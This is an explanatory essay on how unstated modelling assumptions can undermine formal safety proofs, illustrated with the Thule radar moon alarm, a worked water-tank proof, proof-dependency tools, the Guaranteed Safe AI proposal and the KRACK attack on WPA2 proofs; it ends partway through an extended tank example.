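# Unstated modelling assumptions in formal safety guarantees

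## What does a proof about a model say about the world?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will never do some particular harmful thing, such as let two trains occupy the same stretch of track or let a medical pump exceed a set dose. To get such a proof, engineers first describe the system in a formal language precise enough for theorems to follow from it. This description is called a formalization or a model, and the proof is about the model. A computer can check every step, which leaves very little room for doubt about the reasoning, but this does not show that the actual trains or pump behave as the model does. The model's writers must choose which quantities to track, how finely to measure them, how to represent time and which causes to leave out. Most of these choices do not appear among the proof's listed assumptions. If one of them is wrong, the guarantee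 can fail even though the proof contains no error.

### The moon over Thule

A much-discussed case of a bad model comes from the Cold War, and no proof was involved in it. In the autumn of 1960 the United States brought into service the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of enormous radars at Thule in Greenland that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October, days after the station began work, the moon rose into the radars' field of view. According to the declassified Air Force history by Thomas Ray, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the echoes set off alarm level five, the highest then in use, at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains the physics: the radar pulses took 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and come back, but on the screens they looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles.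 (An echo from the edge of the radars' range, about 2,500 nautical miles, takes roughly three hundredths of a second.)

Some accounts of the mood at headquarters describe calm checking and others something close to panic, a difference Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The official studies support the calmer accounts. Ray's study and *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, both report that the system predicted no points of impact for the supposed missiles and that the officers on duty treated the alarm as false. Engineers later changed the system to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer.

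The designers had thought about false echoes. The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarises it, called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The list was sensible, but it omitted the moon. It also omitted vehicles driving near the reflectors, and satellites and their fragments, both of which caused more false reports before engineers dealt with them too.

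Twenty-five years later, in *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked whether proving the warning system correct would have helped. Smith's answer was no, because such a proof doesn't check the program's model against the world. A program that doses patients, for example, uses a model made up of numbers such as body weight and absorption rate, and the rules connecting them. The model leaves out other facts about the patients, such as their taste in music. To prove the program correct, engineers also write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should achieve, in terms of the same model. The proof shows that the program and the specification agree. Smith thought "correctness" a misleading name for this and wanted computer scientists to call it "relative consistency".

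The proof therefore covers only the relation between the program and the model. Smith says that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world. A specification for the Thule system would presumably have required an alarm for echoes of a certain pattern. A program proved to meet that specification would still have raised a false alarm when the rising moon returned such echoes. Smith thinks simulation has the same limit, because the simulator is also built from the model.

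Smith does allow that attempting a proof is useful, because it forces people to set out their model in full, and they often find mistakes while doing so. A separate problem is that a specification can miss what its author wanted. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into two factors A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is not the answer anyone wanted.

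Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, thinks Smith overreaches. Ladkin argues that a description can leave things out without distorting anything, because whether a jacket is red doesn't depend on whether one also mentions its size. He adds that if people had access to the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled anything. They can tell, so they must sometimes be able to describe the world directly. Some programs also have purely mathematical requirements, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, and one can prove exactly that such a program meets its whole requirement, at least if the hardware works. But Smith had already made an exception for mathematics, and Ladkin grants that for the drug dispenser and the missile warning system, one may be unable to establish precisely that the system matches what its users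 intend. The two therefore disagree less than their tone suggests about machines that act on physical surroundings.

The jacket argument still helps to locate the problem. An omission is harmless if the truth of the claim doesn't depend on what was omitted. "A strong echo is arriving from just above the horizon" is true even if the echo comes from the moon, but the truth of "Missiles are arriving" depends on the echo having another source.

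### A tank with an automatic drain

A water tank gives a small example of a model and a guarantee. The tank can hold 10 units of water. At most 1 unit flows in during each time step, and whenever the level is 8 or more, an automatic drain removes 2 units during that step. Can the tank overflow?

Before proving anything, one has to decide what to keep track of. Here one quantity seems to be enough, the water level x, which can be any whole number from 0 to 10. A quantity whose value the model tracks from one moment to the next is a *state variable*. The *state space* is the set of all combinations of values that the state variables can take, and with a single variable that is just the eleven numbers. Next comes the *transition relation*, the rule for which states may follow which. Write i for the inflow during a step, either 0 or 1, and x′ for the level afterwards:

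- if x ≤ 7, then x′ = x + i
- if x ≥ 8, then x′ = x + i − 2

The rule does not fix the inflow i, so every state has two possible successors. From 7 the level can stay at 7 or rise to 8, and from 8 it drops to 6 or 7. A behaviour of the model is any sequence of levels that obeys the rule at each step. A *guarantee* is a property proved to hold in every behaviour the model allows.

The guarantee is that a level that starts at 8 or below never exceeds 8. The proof, by induction, shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it.

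1. At the start x ≤ 8, by assumption.
2. Suppose that x ≤ 8 at some later moment. Since x is a whole number, either x ≤ 7 or x = 8.
3. If x ≤ 7, the drain is shut, and x′ = x + i ≤ 7 + 1 = 8.
4. If x = 8, the drain is open, and x′ = 8 + i − 2 ≤ 7.
5. In both cases x′ ≤ 8, so no single step leads from a level of 8 or below to a level above 8. A behaviour consists of nothing but such steps, so the level never exceeds 8.

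The tank therefore never overflows and always has at least 2 units to spare. A reader can confirm this without induction by checking all eighteen moves, two from each of the nine levels from 0 to 8.

This proof is correct, but it is about sequences of whole numbers. Applying it to water requires the further claim that x is the level in a real tank.

### Where knowledge of the world comes in

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a standard way of writing that claim down. It comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, and Zave gives *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997) as the paper in which it matured. The scheme has three parts:

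- R, the requirement, is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- S, the specification, is what the machine must do at its interface with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and sends.
- W, the domain knowledge, is what holds in the world regardless of the machine.

The three should satisfy

W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means "entails". (Authors differ over the letter for domain knowledge.) Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, stresses that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs some other fact about the world, that fact belongs in W.

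For the tank, R is that water never goes over the rim. The controller can only read a sensor and move a valve, so S is that it holds the drain valve open whenever the sensor reads 8 or more. The rest has to come from W: the sensor reading matches the level, an open valve lets out 2 units per step, no more than 1 unit comes in, and the tank starts no higher than 8. The transition relation above combined W and S. Its second line describes both the controller and the plumbing, and separating them shows how much of the guarantee depends on the plumbing.

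Jackson's own example is a lift. The sensor at each floor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor turns on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. The accuracy of the stop depends entirely on those two facts about the lift. If worn brakes stretched the 8 inches to 10, the same controller would stop the car 1.75 inches above the floor.

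W can be wrong without anything in the proof showing it. In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) work through a case, which they credit to Jackson, in which an aeroplane overshot the runway on landing. The requirement was that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The domain knowledge, W, had two parts: the plane is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning, and the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning. The specification allowed reverse thrust if and only if there were pulses. The requirement follows from these three statements. But the runway was wet, and the plane skidded along on a film of water without its wheels turning. The sensors gave no pulses, so the system blocked reverse thrust when the pilot tried to engage it.

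The same slides separate proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which is empirical work. A related distinction, between "verification" and "validation", is now common in AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, uses "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification and "validation" for making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Checking W would fall under validation, as would asking whether anyone should have wanted R.

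Modellers also have some incentive to add assumptions to W. When an attempt to derive R fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: strengthen the specification, weaken the requirement, or strengthen the domain knowledge. The third is often the easiest, since it takes only another sentence about how the world behaves. This is good engineering if the sentence is true, but the proof still goes through if it is false.

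### Stated and unstated assumptions

In the runway case, as the slides reconstruct it, the false belief was at least written down, so someone reading "moving on the runway if and only if the wheels are turning" could have asked about rain. A *stated assumption* is a hypothesis or axiom that appears as a sentence inside the formalization. The tank proof has two of these, that the level starts at 8 or below and that the inflow is never more than 1. Removing either one makes the proof fail, and this is a good way to find out what the assumption was for.

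The tank guarantee also depends on conditions that are never stated. Water must enter only through the inflow, so nobody may empty a bucket into the tank. The drain must not clog. The level must also move in whole units, because step 2 of the proof divides the possibilities into "7 or below" and "exactly 8", which leaves out a level of 7.5. The hypotheses don't include "x is a whole number" because that was settled earlier, when x was introduced as a whole-number quantity. Each of these conditions is an *unstated modelling assumption*, something that must be true of the world for the guarantee to hold but is built into the model's structure instead of being written as a sentence.

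Unstated assumptions are harder to question than stated ones. A critic who doubts the limit on inflow can dispute the line that states it. But the assumption that the drain works is not written down anywhere, and a critic who suspects a blockage can't even describe one in the model's terms, because the only state variable is the water level.

The boundary between stated and unstated assumptions depends on how someone chose to write the model. Adding a second state variable for the condition of the drain, and a hypothesis that the drain always works, would turn an unstated assumption into a stated one. Ladkin recommends something similar for hardware, which is to prove that either the system does P or the hardware has failed, instead of proving that the system does P. This is honest and useful, but somebody has to have thought of the failure first. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator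 that specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but omits that the refrigerator mustn't be a plastic bag or fling projectiles when the door opens. Jackson similarly argues that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so the most one can do is keep the error small, for example by giving each basic term a "designation", a written rule for recognising what it refers to. If that's right, W is never finished, and every guarantee about a physical system leaves some assumptions unstated.

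### Guaranteed safe AI

A prominent proposal for making advanced AI safe has the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* supplies a proof, or failing that something like a bound on the probability of harm, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the tank example, the transition relation is the world model, "the level never exceeds 8" is the specification, and the induction serves as the verifier. Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its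 environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, which means allowing for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Whether anyone can build such a world model for a powerful AI system is disputed. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to one objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". The tank's model does make the limit on inflow explicit, but it leaves unstated the assumption that the drain doesn't clog. The verifier wouldn't detect this omission, because it takes the world model as given.

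## Why do tools that list a proof's assumptions miss the modelling choices?

A *dependency tool* is software that reports which of the stated assumptions a proof used. Such tools catch real mistakes, but they can only list assumptions that somebody wrote down, so they can't report that a model has no variable for the condition of a drain.

### What the tools return

Some of these tools are part of proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs people write in them. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the command `#print axioms` in the proof assistant Lean lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those used only by other theorems that its proof cites. Three of the axioms that can appear in the list are a standard part of Lean's logic, but most others are worth checking. For example, `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is unfinished.

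The other kind comes from solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of formulas or show that none exist. To prove that some assumptions imply a property, an engineer gives the solver the assumptions and the negation of the property. If no values satisfy them all, the property follows. Many solvers can then return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the supplied formulas that is contradictory by itself. Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, explain that the solver Z3 tracks which formulas its proof used and returns those, without trying to make the set small. Their own tool removes formulas one at a time and restores any whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. On standard test problems, this made the cores 45% smaller on average.

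*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) extends the idea to systems that change over time. It treats the transition relation as a list of conditions and looks for a subset that is enough to prove the property. Its example is a filter that combines its input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds that to a running total. The total can never be negative, no matter how the first stage combines its inputs, so the core leaves that stage out. If a proof uses surprisingly little of a model, the engineer may have built the model wrongly or chosen too weak a property. Ghassabani and colleagues also warn that a property can have several minimal cores. If a and b are both always true, "a or b" follows from either one alone, so a condition missing from one core may still appear in another.

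### The tank's dependency list

Suppose that someone proving the tank guarantee supplies three hypotheses:

1. The level starts at 8 or below.
2. At most 1 unit flows in during each step.
3. The outdoor temperature is always above 5 °C.

Removing them one at a time shows which ones the proof needs. Without the first, the tank could start at 9, which already breaks the guarantee. Without the second, 3 units could arrive when the level is 7 and bring it to 10. Removing the third makes no difference, because nothing else in the model mentions temperature. The tool therefore keeps the first two hypotheses and drops the third. Lean gives the same answer if the engineer declares all three as axioms. (If they are instead conditions in the theorem's own statement, `#print axioms` lists none of them, and a reader has to look at the statement.)

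The list doesn't include "the drain never jams", because no sentence in the model mentions jamming. A tool that also tried removing the two lines of the transition relation would keep both, including the line "if x ≥ 8, then x′ = x + i − 2". That would at least direct a reader to the right place. But the line is only arithmetic, so the reader would need to know something about drains to see what could go wrong.

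The hypothesis that the tool dropped might even be the most important one. If frost can jam the drain, the real tank is safe only in mild weather. The tool correctly dropped the temperature hypothesis because the proof doesn't need it, but an engineer who read the output as a list of the tank's safety requirements would delete the only mention of temperature.

The core also omits the assumption that x is a whole number, which the induction needed. The engineer has to declare x's type before asserting anything about it, and here the type is integer. A core contains only assertions, so it never includes this declaration.

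### Why a better tool of the same kind would not help

The tank example follows a general pattern, which a short argument sets out:

1. A dependency tool relates a proved sentence to the sentences from which somebody derived it. This fits the usual picture of a logical system, which Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, describes as a language whose sentences state goals and axioms, plus rules for deriving new sentences from old ones.
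2. Nobody can write a sentence in such a language before choosing its vocabulary, which for a model includes the variables and their types.
3. The decision to use this vocabulary and not another is not one of the sentences written in it.
4. The tool returns some of the sentences it received, so its output can't include that decision.

Some tools report more than axioms. A Lean package called gonzalgo, listed on the package index Reservoir, also tracks definitions, and separates theorems that mention a definition in their statement from those that use it only in their proof. When run on Lean's main mathematics library, it found that 61% of about 530,000 theorems depend on the axiom of choice. A tool like this could report that the tank theorem is about whole numbers, so the fourth step needs a qualification. Software can list the types and variables in a model, but it can't determine from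 the model alone which others should have been included.

Lean's manual describes a related limit in its section *Validating a Lean Proof*. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. The strictest check in that section is meant for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and it uses several independently written checkers. It still assumes that nobody made a mistake in writing the theorem to be proved.

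The idea of a state carries a particularly important assumption of this sort. *Model checking* verifies a system by searching through all the states it can reach. Furtek points out in *A Theory and Calculus for Reasoning about Sequential Behavior* that model checking takes as an axiom that a state completely determines the set of possible next states. In the tank model, if the level is 7, the next level is 7 or 8, however the water got to 7.

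This would be false for a slightly different drain, one that opens at 8 and stays open until the level has fallen to 5. If the level has just risen from 6 to 7, the drain is shut and the next level is 7 or 8. If it has just fallen from 8 to 7, the drain is still open and the next level is 5 or 6. The level alone no longer determines what can happen next, although the last two levels together do. Furtek uses "partial state" for a description that covers only some of a system's variables, such as the level alone, and notes that it takes a sequence of partial states to determine what may follow.

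The guarantee happens to hold after this change, because a drain that stays open longer only removes more water. The water level also doesn't show whether the drain is currently jammed, and if it is, the guarantee fails.

The assumption that the past matters only through the present level doesn't appear on any line of the tank proof. It comes from the form of the transition relation, which connects one current state to one next state and leaves out anything earlier. Ghassabani and colleagues define a transition relation this way, so their method can discard conditions within the relation but can't test the assumption built into its form. Furtek's calculus starts instead from a weaker axiom, that any consecutive stretch of a possible behaviour is itself possible, but its users must still decide which variables to describe.

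### Assumptions from the method and from the model

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, give examples from software security. They warn developers about two sources of what they call implicit hypotheses: the formal method itself and the choices made in modelling.

Their examples of the first kind come from B, a method for developing programs by proof, and from the proof assistant Coq. In B, any abstract set a developer declares is automatically finite and non-empty. A developer who forgets this can write a specification that contradicts it. The tools give no warning, and the automatic prover will use the contradiction to prove whatever the developer asks. In the Coq example, someone defines a two-coloured list as a red or blue item added to an existing two-coloured list, but forgets to provide an empty list to start from. No such list can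 exist, so any claim about all two-coloured lists is provable. The proof of such a claim needs no extra axioms, so an axiom listing would not reveal the mistake.

In a third example, the B specification of an airlock contains the invariant that its two doors are never both open. In B, this means that the invariant holds after each operation finishes, though many readers would take it to mean that it holds at every moment. A malicious developer could therefore write an operation that opens the first door, opens the second, waits, and locks the second again, and the proof would still succeed.

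Tools can find some hidden assumptions of this kind. Jaeger and Hardin report that checking B's logic in Coq exposed several supposed theorems that don't follow from B's rules as written. One was that if two ordered pairs are equal, their first elements are equal. This looked so obvious that nobody had checked it, and provers for B had in effect been using it as an extra axiom. A formal check could find this assumption because it was a sentence.

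Jaeger and Hardin's most telling example of a modelling choice is about types, and comes from earlier work by Clulow. PKCS#11 is an interface for devices that store cryptographic keys. Users can have a device encrypt or decrypt a message, or export one key encrypted under another so that a second device can import it. The device should never reveal a key in readable form. In a model that gives encrypted messages and encrypted keys different types, one can prove that no sequence of requests reveals a sensitive key. But on real devices the two look the same. An attacker can export key K encrypted under key W, then have the device decrypt the result with W as if it were a message, and the device returns K.

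The attack contradicts no axiom of the model. The model's types don't allow an encrypted key to be submitted for decryption as a message, so the dangerous request can't be written down in it. But most programming languages discard type information when they compile a program, and nothing on the device enforced the distinction between keys and messages.

Jaeger and Hardin's other example is the assumption that only the model's operations can change the state, which they call closure. Showing that every operation preserves an invariant is enough only if this assumption holds. But another program may edit the same files, or an attacker may interfere with the electronics. Emptying a bucket of water into the tank also violates closure.

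### "Nothing else affects the level"

A defender of dependency tools could reply that engineers should just write such assumptions down. If the guarantee holds only when nothing else affects the level, they can add that condition as an axiom, and the tool will report it.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied axioms of this kind. In lecture slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give rules under which an object breaks if it is fragile and is dropped, or if a bomb goes off next to it. They then assume that these are the only ways it can break. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, calls the resulting sentences explanation-closure axioms, because they supply a complete set of possible explanations for a type of change. Schubert's later *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes how Raymond Reiter showed that these axioms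 can be derived from the known effects of actions. The derivation assumes that the known effects cover every way the change can come about.

The tank's language has no word for "something else", so it needs a new variable. Let u be the net amount of water that enters during a step for any reason not already in the model. The transition relation becomes:

- if x ≤ 7, then x′ = x + i + u
- if x ≥ 8, then x′ = x + i − 2 + u

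The new axiom is u = 0. A dependency tool will keep it because the proof fails without it. A bucket of water now counts as a positive u, and so does a jammed drain. The jammed drain makes u equal to 2 whenever the level is 8 or more, because 2 units that should have left remain.

This is an improvement because a critic can now dispute the axiom, and an operator with flow meters can test it by comparing the change in level with the measured inflow and outflow. The engineer can also ask how much unexplained water the tank can take without overflowing. If u is at most 1, the level can reach at most 9 from 7 or below, 8 from 8, and 9 from 9, so it never exceeds 9 and the tank still doesn't overflow. If u can be 2, the level can climb from 8 to 9, then to 10, then over the rim. "Nothing else affects the level" was therefore a stronger assumption than the engineer needed, but nobody could have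 worked that out until u was named.

But the larger language also rests on unstated choices. It represents the level by one number, although water sloshing in a real tank can spill at one end while the average level is low. It records the level only at the end of each step, and it fixes the rim at 10. An engineer could add variables for these too, but the same argument would apply to the new language.

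### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ran into this regress while trying to give computers common sense, and in *Circumscription* (1980) he called it the *qualification problem*. A rule for crossing a river by rowing boat should require that the boat has oars and rowlocks, that they are unbroken, and that they fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another.

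McCarthy develops the point with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The usual way to solve it by computer is to describe each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so that the task is to get from 331 to 000. McCarthy concludes that this state space doesn't follow from the wording of the puzzle. Someone could suggest walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say that there isn't one. If the questioner rules out bridges, the same person can suggest a helicopter, or object that the boat might leak. A bridge upstream wouldn't contradict anything in the puzzle, but it would make the three-number description wrong. Similarly, a jammed drain is compatible with both hypotheses that the tool kept, but it would make the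 tank model wrong.

McCarthy proposed circumscription, a formal way of jumping to a conclusion. One assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts require to have it. If the property is "prevents the use of the boat", and nothing known prevents its use, one concludes that the boat is usable. The language must therefore be able to refer to "something wrong with the boat", much as the tank model needed u.

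Circumscription also departs from ordinary logic, in which adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Dependency lists rely on this property, since premises that are enough to prove a conclusion remain enough whatever else is added. A circumscribed conclusion may have to be withdrawn when somebody mentions a leak, so it depends on the absence of other relevant facts as well as on the facts used. McCarthy accepts this. In a puzzle, everyone agrees that there are no extra objects, but at a real river the same conclusion is only a conjecture.

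### Can the regress stop?

In practice, many omissions are as harmless as the one in Ladkin's jacket example, since most facts about a tank's surroundings don't affect its water. A catch-all variable such as u also saves the engineer from listing every possible cause, because anyone who can show that u stays at or below 1 doesn't need to know whether the extra water comes from rain or a careless cleaner. The engineer can sensibly stop adding to the tank model once the remaining errors are small enough for the tank's spare capacity to absorb.

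The tank has a margin because harm comes through a single quantity that operators can measure, but the key-storage device has none, because one unforeseen sequence of requests reveals the whole key. Jaeger and Hardin add that any successful attack on a proven system must violate at least one of the proof's hypotheses, stated or not, which makes the hypotheses a good place for an attacker to start. An omission that would rarely cause an accident can therefore be a serious weakness if someone is looking for it.

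McCarthy doubts that we can use probabilities to decide which causes are unlikely enough to leave out, because people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they have even considered bridges and sea monsters, let alone given them probabilities. A long record of u would partly answer this objection, because it would show how often the level changed without explanation, whatever the reason. However, it would provide little information about conditions the tank has not yet been exposed to.

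No tool can list the modelling choices, so Jaeger and Hardin recommend that developers document how they arrived at the formal specification, including why they made their choices and which aspects of the system they left out. For the tank, a useful first entry would be that the model has no variable for the drain's condition.

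## How does the choice of state variables change what can be proved?

The security proofs for WPA2, a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, had a gap like the tank model's missing drain variable. The first published attack that used this gap came twelve years later.

### The handshake and the packet counter

When a laptop or phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it already shares a secret with the access point (usually a router). On a home network this secret comes from the password. The two devices use it to agree on a fresh session key by exchanging four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

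1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client, meaning the laptop or phone, picks a random number of its own. It computes the session key from the two numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same session key. It then sends the client a second key, the group key, which protects broadcasts to everyone on the network.
4. The client confirms that message 3 has arrived.

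The client can compute the session key once it has message 1, but it doesn't encrypt ordinary traffic until it *installs* the key after message 3. Installing the key also sets a packet counter to its starting value. The client then raises the counter by one for each packet and feeds the key and the counter into the cipher. The cipher produces a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, which the client combines with the data.

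A counter value must never repeat under the same key. To see why, write m for the data, k for the keystream and ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The encrypted packet is m ⊕ k. If two packets m₁ and m₂ use the same keystream, an eavesdropper can combine their encrypted forms, and the keystream cancels:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An eavesdropper who can guess m₁, which is often possible because much network traffic follows fixed formats, can now work out m₂.

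### Two proofs and the gap between them

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a separate proof for each part of the protocol, including the handshake. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i*, from the same year, reached a similar conclusion by another method and also covered "universal composition", a standard of security meant to hold whatever other protocols run alongside. Other researchers proved that CCMP, the most widely used of WPA2's encryption methods, is secure as long as no counter value repeats under a key. Brzuska and Jacobsen published another analysis, *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11*, as late as March 2017.

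Later that year Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven, showed how to break WPA2 without guessing the password. Wireless messages sometimes get lost, so an access point that receives no message 4 sends message 3 again. A client that follows the standard accepts the repeated message and reinstalls the same session key, which resets the packet counter to its starting value. The client then encrypts new packets with keystreams it has already used. An attacker between the two devices can cause this by blocking message 4. This is called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

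Windows and Apple's iOS turned out to be immune to this version of the attack because they ignored repeats of message 3, in violation of the standard. (Both were still open to a related attack on the group key.)

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* points out that the attack doesn't contradict the handshake proofs. They establish that the session key stays private and that each side confirms the other's identity, and both remain true during the attack. But the proofs don't model when a client installs the key, so they can't represent a client installing it twice.

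When the news broke, the cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar diagnosis in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), arguing that people had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently not at the two together. The encryption proofs did state the condition that mattered, that counter values never repeat. A careful reader could have asked what ensures this, but could not have found the answer in the handshake proof because it did not include a packet counter.

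Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the proof by He and colleagues, and any one of them was enough to hide the attack:

- The model ignores the properties of the encryption layer, so reusing a counter value would do no harm in it.
- It tracks the sequence number of the group key but none of the other counters. It also asserts that this number only ever increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard.
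- It treats each protocol as a straight line of steps, which leaves out the moves by which a client goes back and handles message 3 again.

Adding a variable for the packet counter would not have been enough, because the counter would never have reset in a straight-line model. Even if it had, the attacker would have gained nothing without a rule describing what repeated values reveal.

### A model with installation and counters

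Cremers and colleagues built a model that includes all three. They analysed it with Tamarin, a program that looks for either a proof that a protocol has some property or a sequence of steps that violates it, and assumed an attacker who controls the whole network. The model tracks which keys each device has installed and the values of its counters. It covers the four-way handshake, the later exchanges that replace the group key, and a sleep mode that lets clients save power. Vanhoef and Piessens had already used sleep mode in attacks, even though it looks irrelevant to security. Cremers and colleagues suspect that nobody had analysed WPA2 in such detail before because features like this share counters with other mechanisms, and their interactions are hard to predict.

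The model also assumes that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value learns the key itself. Real attackers usually gain less, but Cremers and colleagues chose the worst case because a proof that holds against a stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one. A useful side effect is that any proof that the key stays secret must now rule out harmful counter reuse, whereas in the 2005 work the session key could stay secret while the traffic leaked.

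Without countermeasures the model exhibits the key reinstallation attacks. Cremers and colleagues then added two countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed:

- A client must not reset the counter of a key that it currently has installed.
- A client must delete its group key before entering sleep mode.

With these countermeasures in place, they proved that the shared secret, the session key and the group keys stay secret, and that the two devices agree on the data they exchanged in the handshake. The secrecy results assume that the attacker hasn't obtained the relevant shared secrets in some other way, such as by watching someone type the password. The first countermeasure matters most because the session key isn't safe without it.

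The analysis took about 70 lemmas, or intermediate results. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, in around two hours on an eight-core machine. Nearly all of that time went on two lemmas, which state that neither device ever reuses a counter value when encrypting. Earlier proofs had left this part out. The long proving time doesn't excuse the omission, but it may explain why a modeller would be tempted to make it.

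### What the larger model leaves out

After the first attacks, the body responsible for the Wi-Fi standard added an official countermeasure, but *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed a way around it. An attacker gets a client to install a new group key, then tricks it into reinstalling the previous one. A client that compares an incoming key only with the one it has installed won't notice, because the old key is no longer installed. Reinstalling the old key resets the counter that the client uses to reject repeated broadcasts, so the attacker can replay old broadcasts.

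In the model by Cremers and colleagues, a client remembers only its latest group key. They acknowledge that clients may have to remember several to avoid reinstalling an old one, but they neither proved that such a reinstallation is impossible in their model nor found an attack. Replayed broadcasts don't violate any of the properties they did prove. The secrecy proofs therefore don't need a state variable for past group keys, although a proof about replayed broadcasts might.

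One of the six assumptions that Cremers and colleagues list is that, within a single connection, a device never runs the four-way handshake and the group-key exchange at the same time. This follows from their decision to record progress through both exchanges in the same variable, which can hold only one position at once. They defend the choice by quoting the standard, and because they describe it in the paper, a reader can dispute it. But a dependency tool run on the model would not report the assumption, because no formula imposes it.

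The other assumption is that messages leave a device's queue in the order they entered. This one is a formula in the model, so a tool could report it. But Vanhoef and Piessens describe how Wi-Fi chips may reorder outgoing packets by priority, and how the receiver keeps a separate replay counter for each priority channel. This doesn't show that the 2020 proofs fail for real devices, but it is a reasonable first thing for a sceptic to check.

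The model leaves out side channels (such as the time a device takes to respond), the rest of the Wi-Fi standard, and the decisions of the people who write the software. Those decisions have already caused security flaws. In one, named Kr00k, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending messages after the client had disconnected. Another affected a program that Linux and Android devices use to join networks. The standard suggests clearing parts of the session key from memory after installing it, and this program apparently did so. When message 3 arrived again, the program installed a key made entirely of zeros, which anyone can guess. Finding this flaw in advance would have required a model with a variable for what remains in the program's memory.

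### When is it safe to drop a variable?

No model can track everything, and even automatic tools can search only a limited number of states, so engineers have to drop variables. The simplest ones to drop safely are those that can't influence the property being checked. A mechanical procedure can find them in a specification. It starts with the variables that the property mentions and repeatedly adds every variable on which those already included depend. When there are no more to add, the remaining variables can be dropped.

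In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998), Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues automatically removed irrelevant variables from the specification of a control panel for US military weapons. The full specification had infinitely many states. After they also simplified the ranges of certain variables, a model checker found a sequence of events that broke one of six safety properties. They ran the sequence in a simulator of the full specification and confirmed that the defect was real and could have damaged the weapons system. The work took slightly more than one person-week, including translating the contractor's specification into their notation.

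Each reduced model was built for a single property, because a variable that is irrelevant to one property may be essential to another. The packet counter in WPA2, for example, is essential to keeping traffic private but irrelevant to whether the handshake reveals the session key. Similarly, *Project 04*, a Stanford course report from 2004, leaves the encrypted group key in message 3 out of its handshake model as "not functional in the separate 4-way handshake protocol". That judgement is fair for the handshake by itself, but the word "separate" limits it to that case.

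Like the dependency tool that dropped the outdoor temperature, this method judges relevance only by what is in the specification.

### Forgetting the drain or fixing it

Engineers sometimes want to make a model smaller by removing a variable that matters. The two ways to remove it have very different consequences, as the tank example shows once its model includes the condition of the drain.

Let d be a second state variable, which is either "working" or "jammed" and can change at any step. A state is now a pair (x, d), and the transition relation for the level becomes:

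- if x ≤ 7, then x′ = x + i
- if x ≥ 8 and the drain is working, then x′ = x + i − 2
- if x ≥ 8 and the drain is jammed, then x′ = x + i

The level now needs one more value, 11, to represent water over the rim. A tank that reaches 11 stays there. As before, the level starts at 8 or below.

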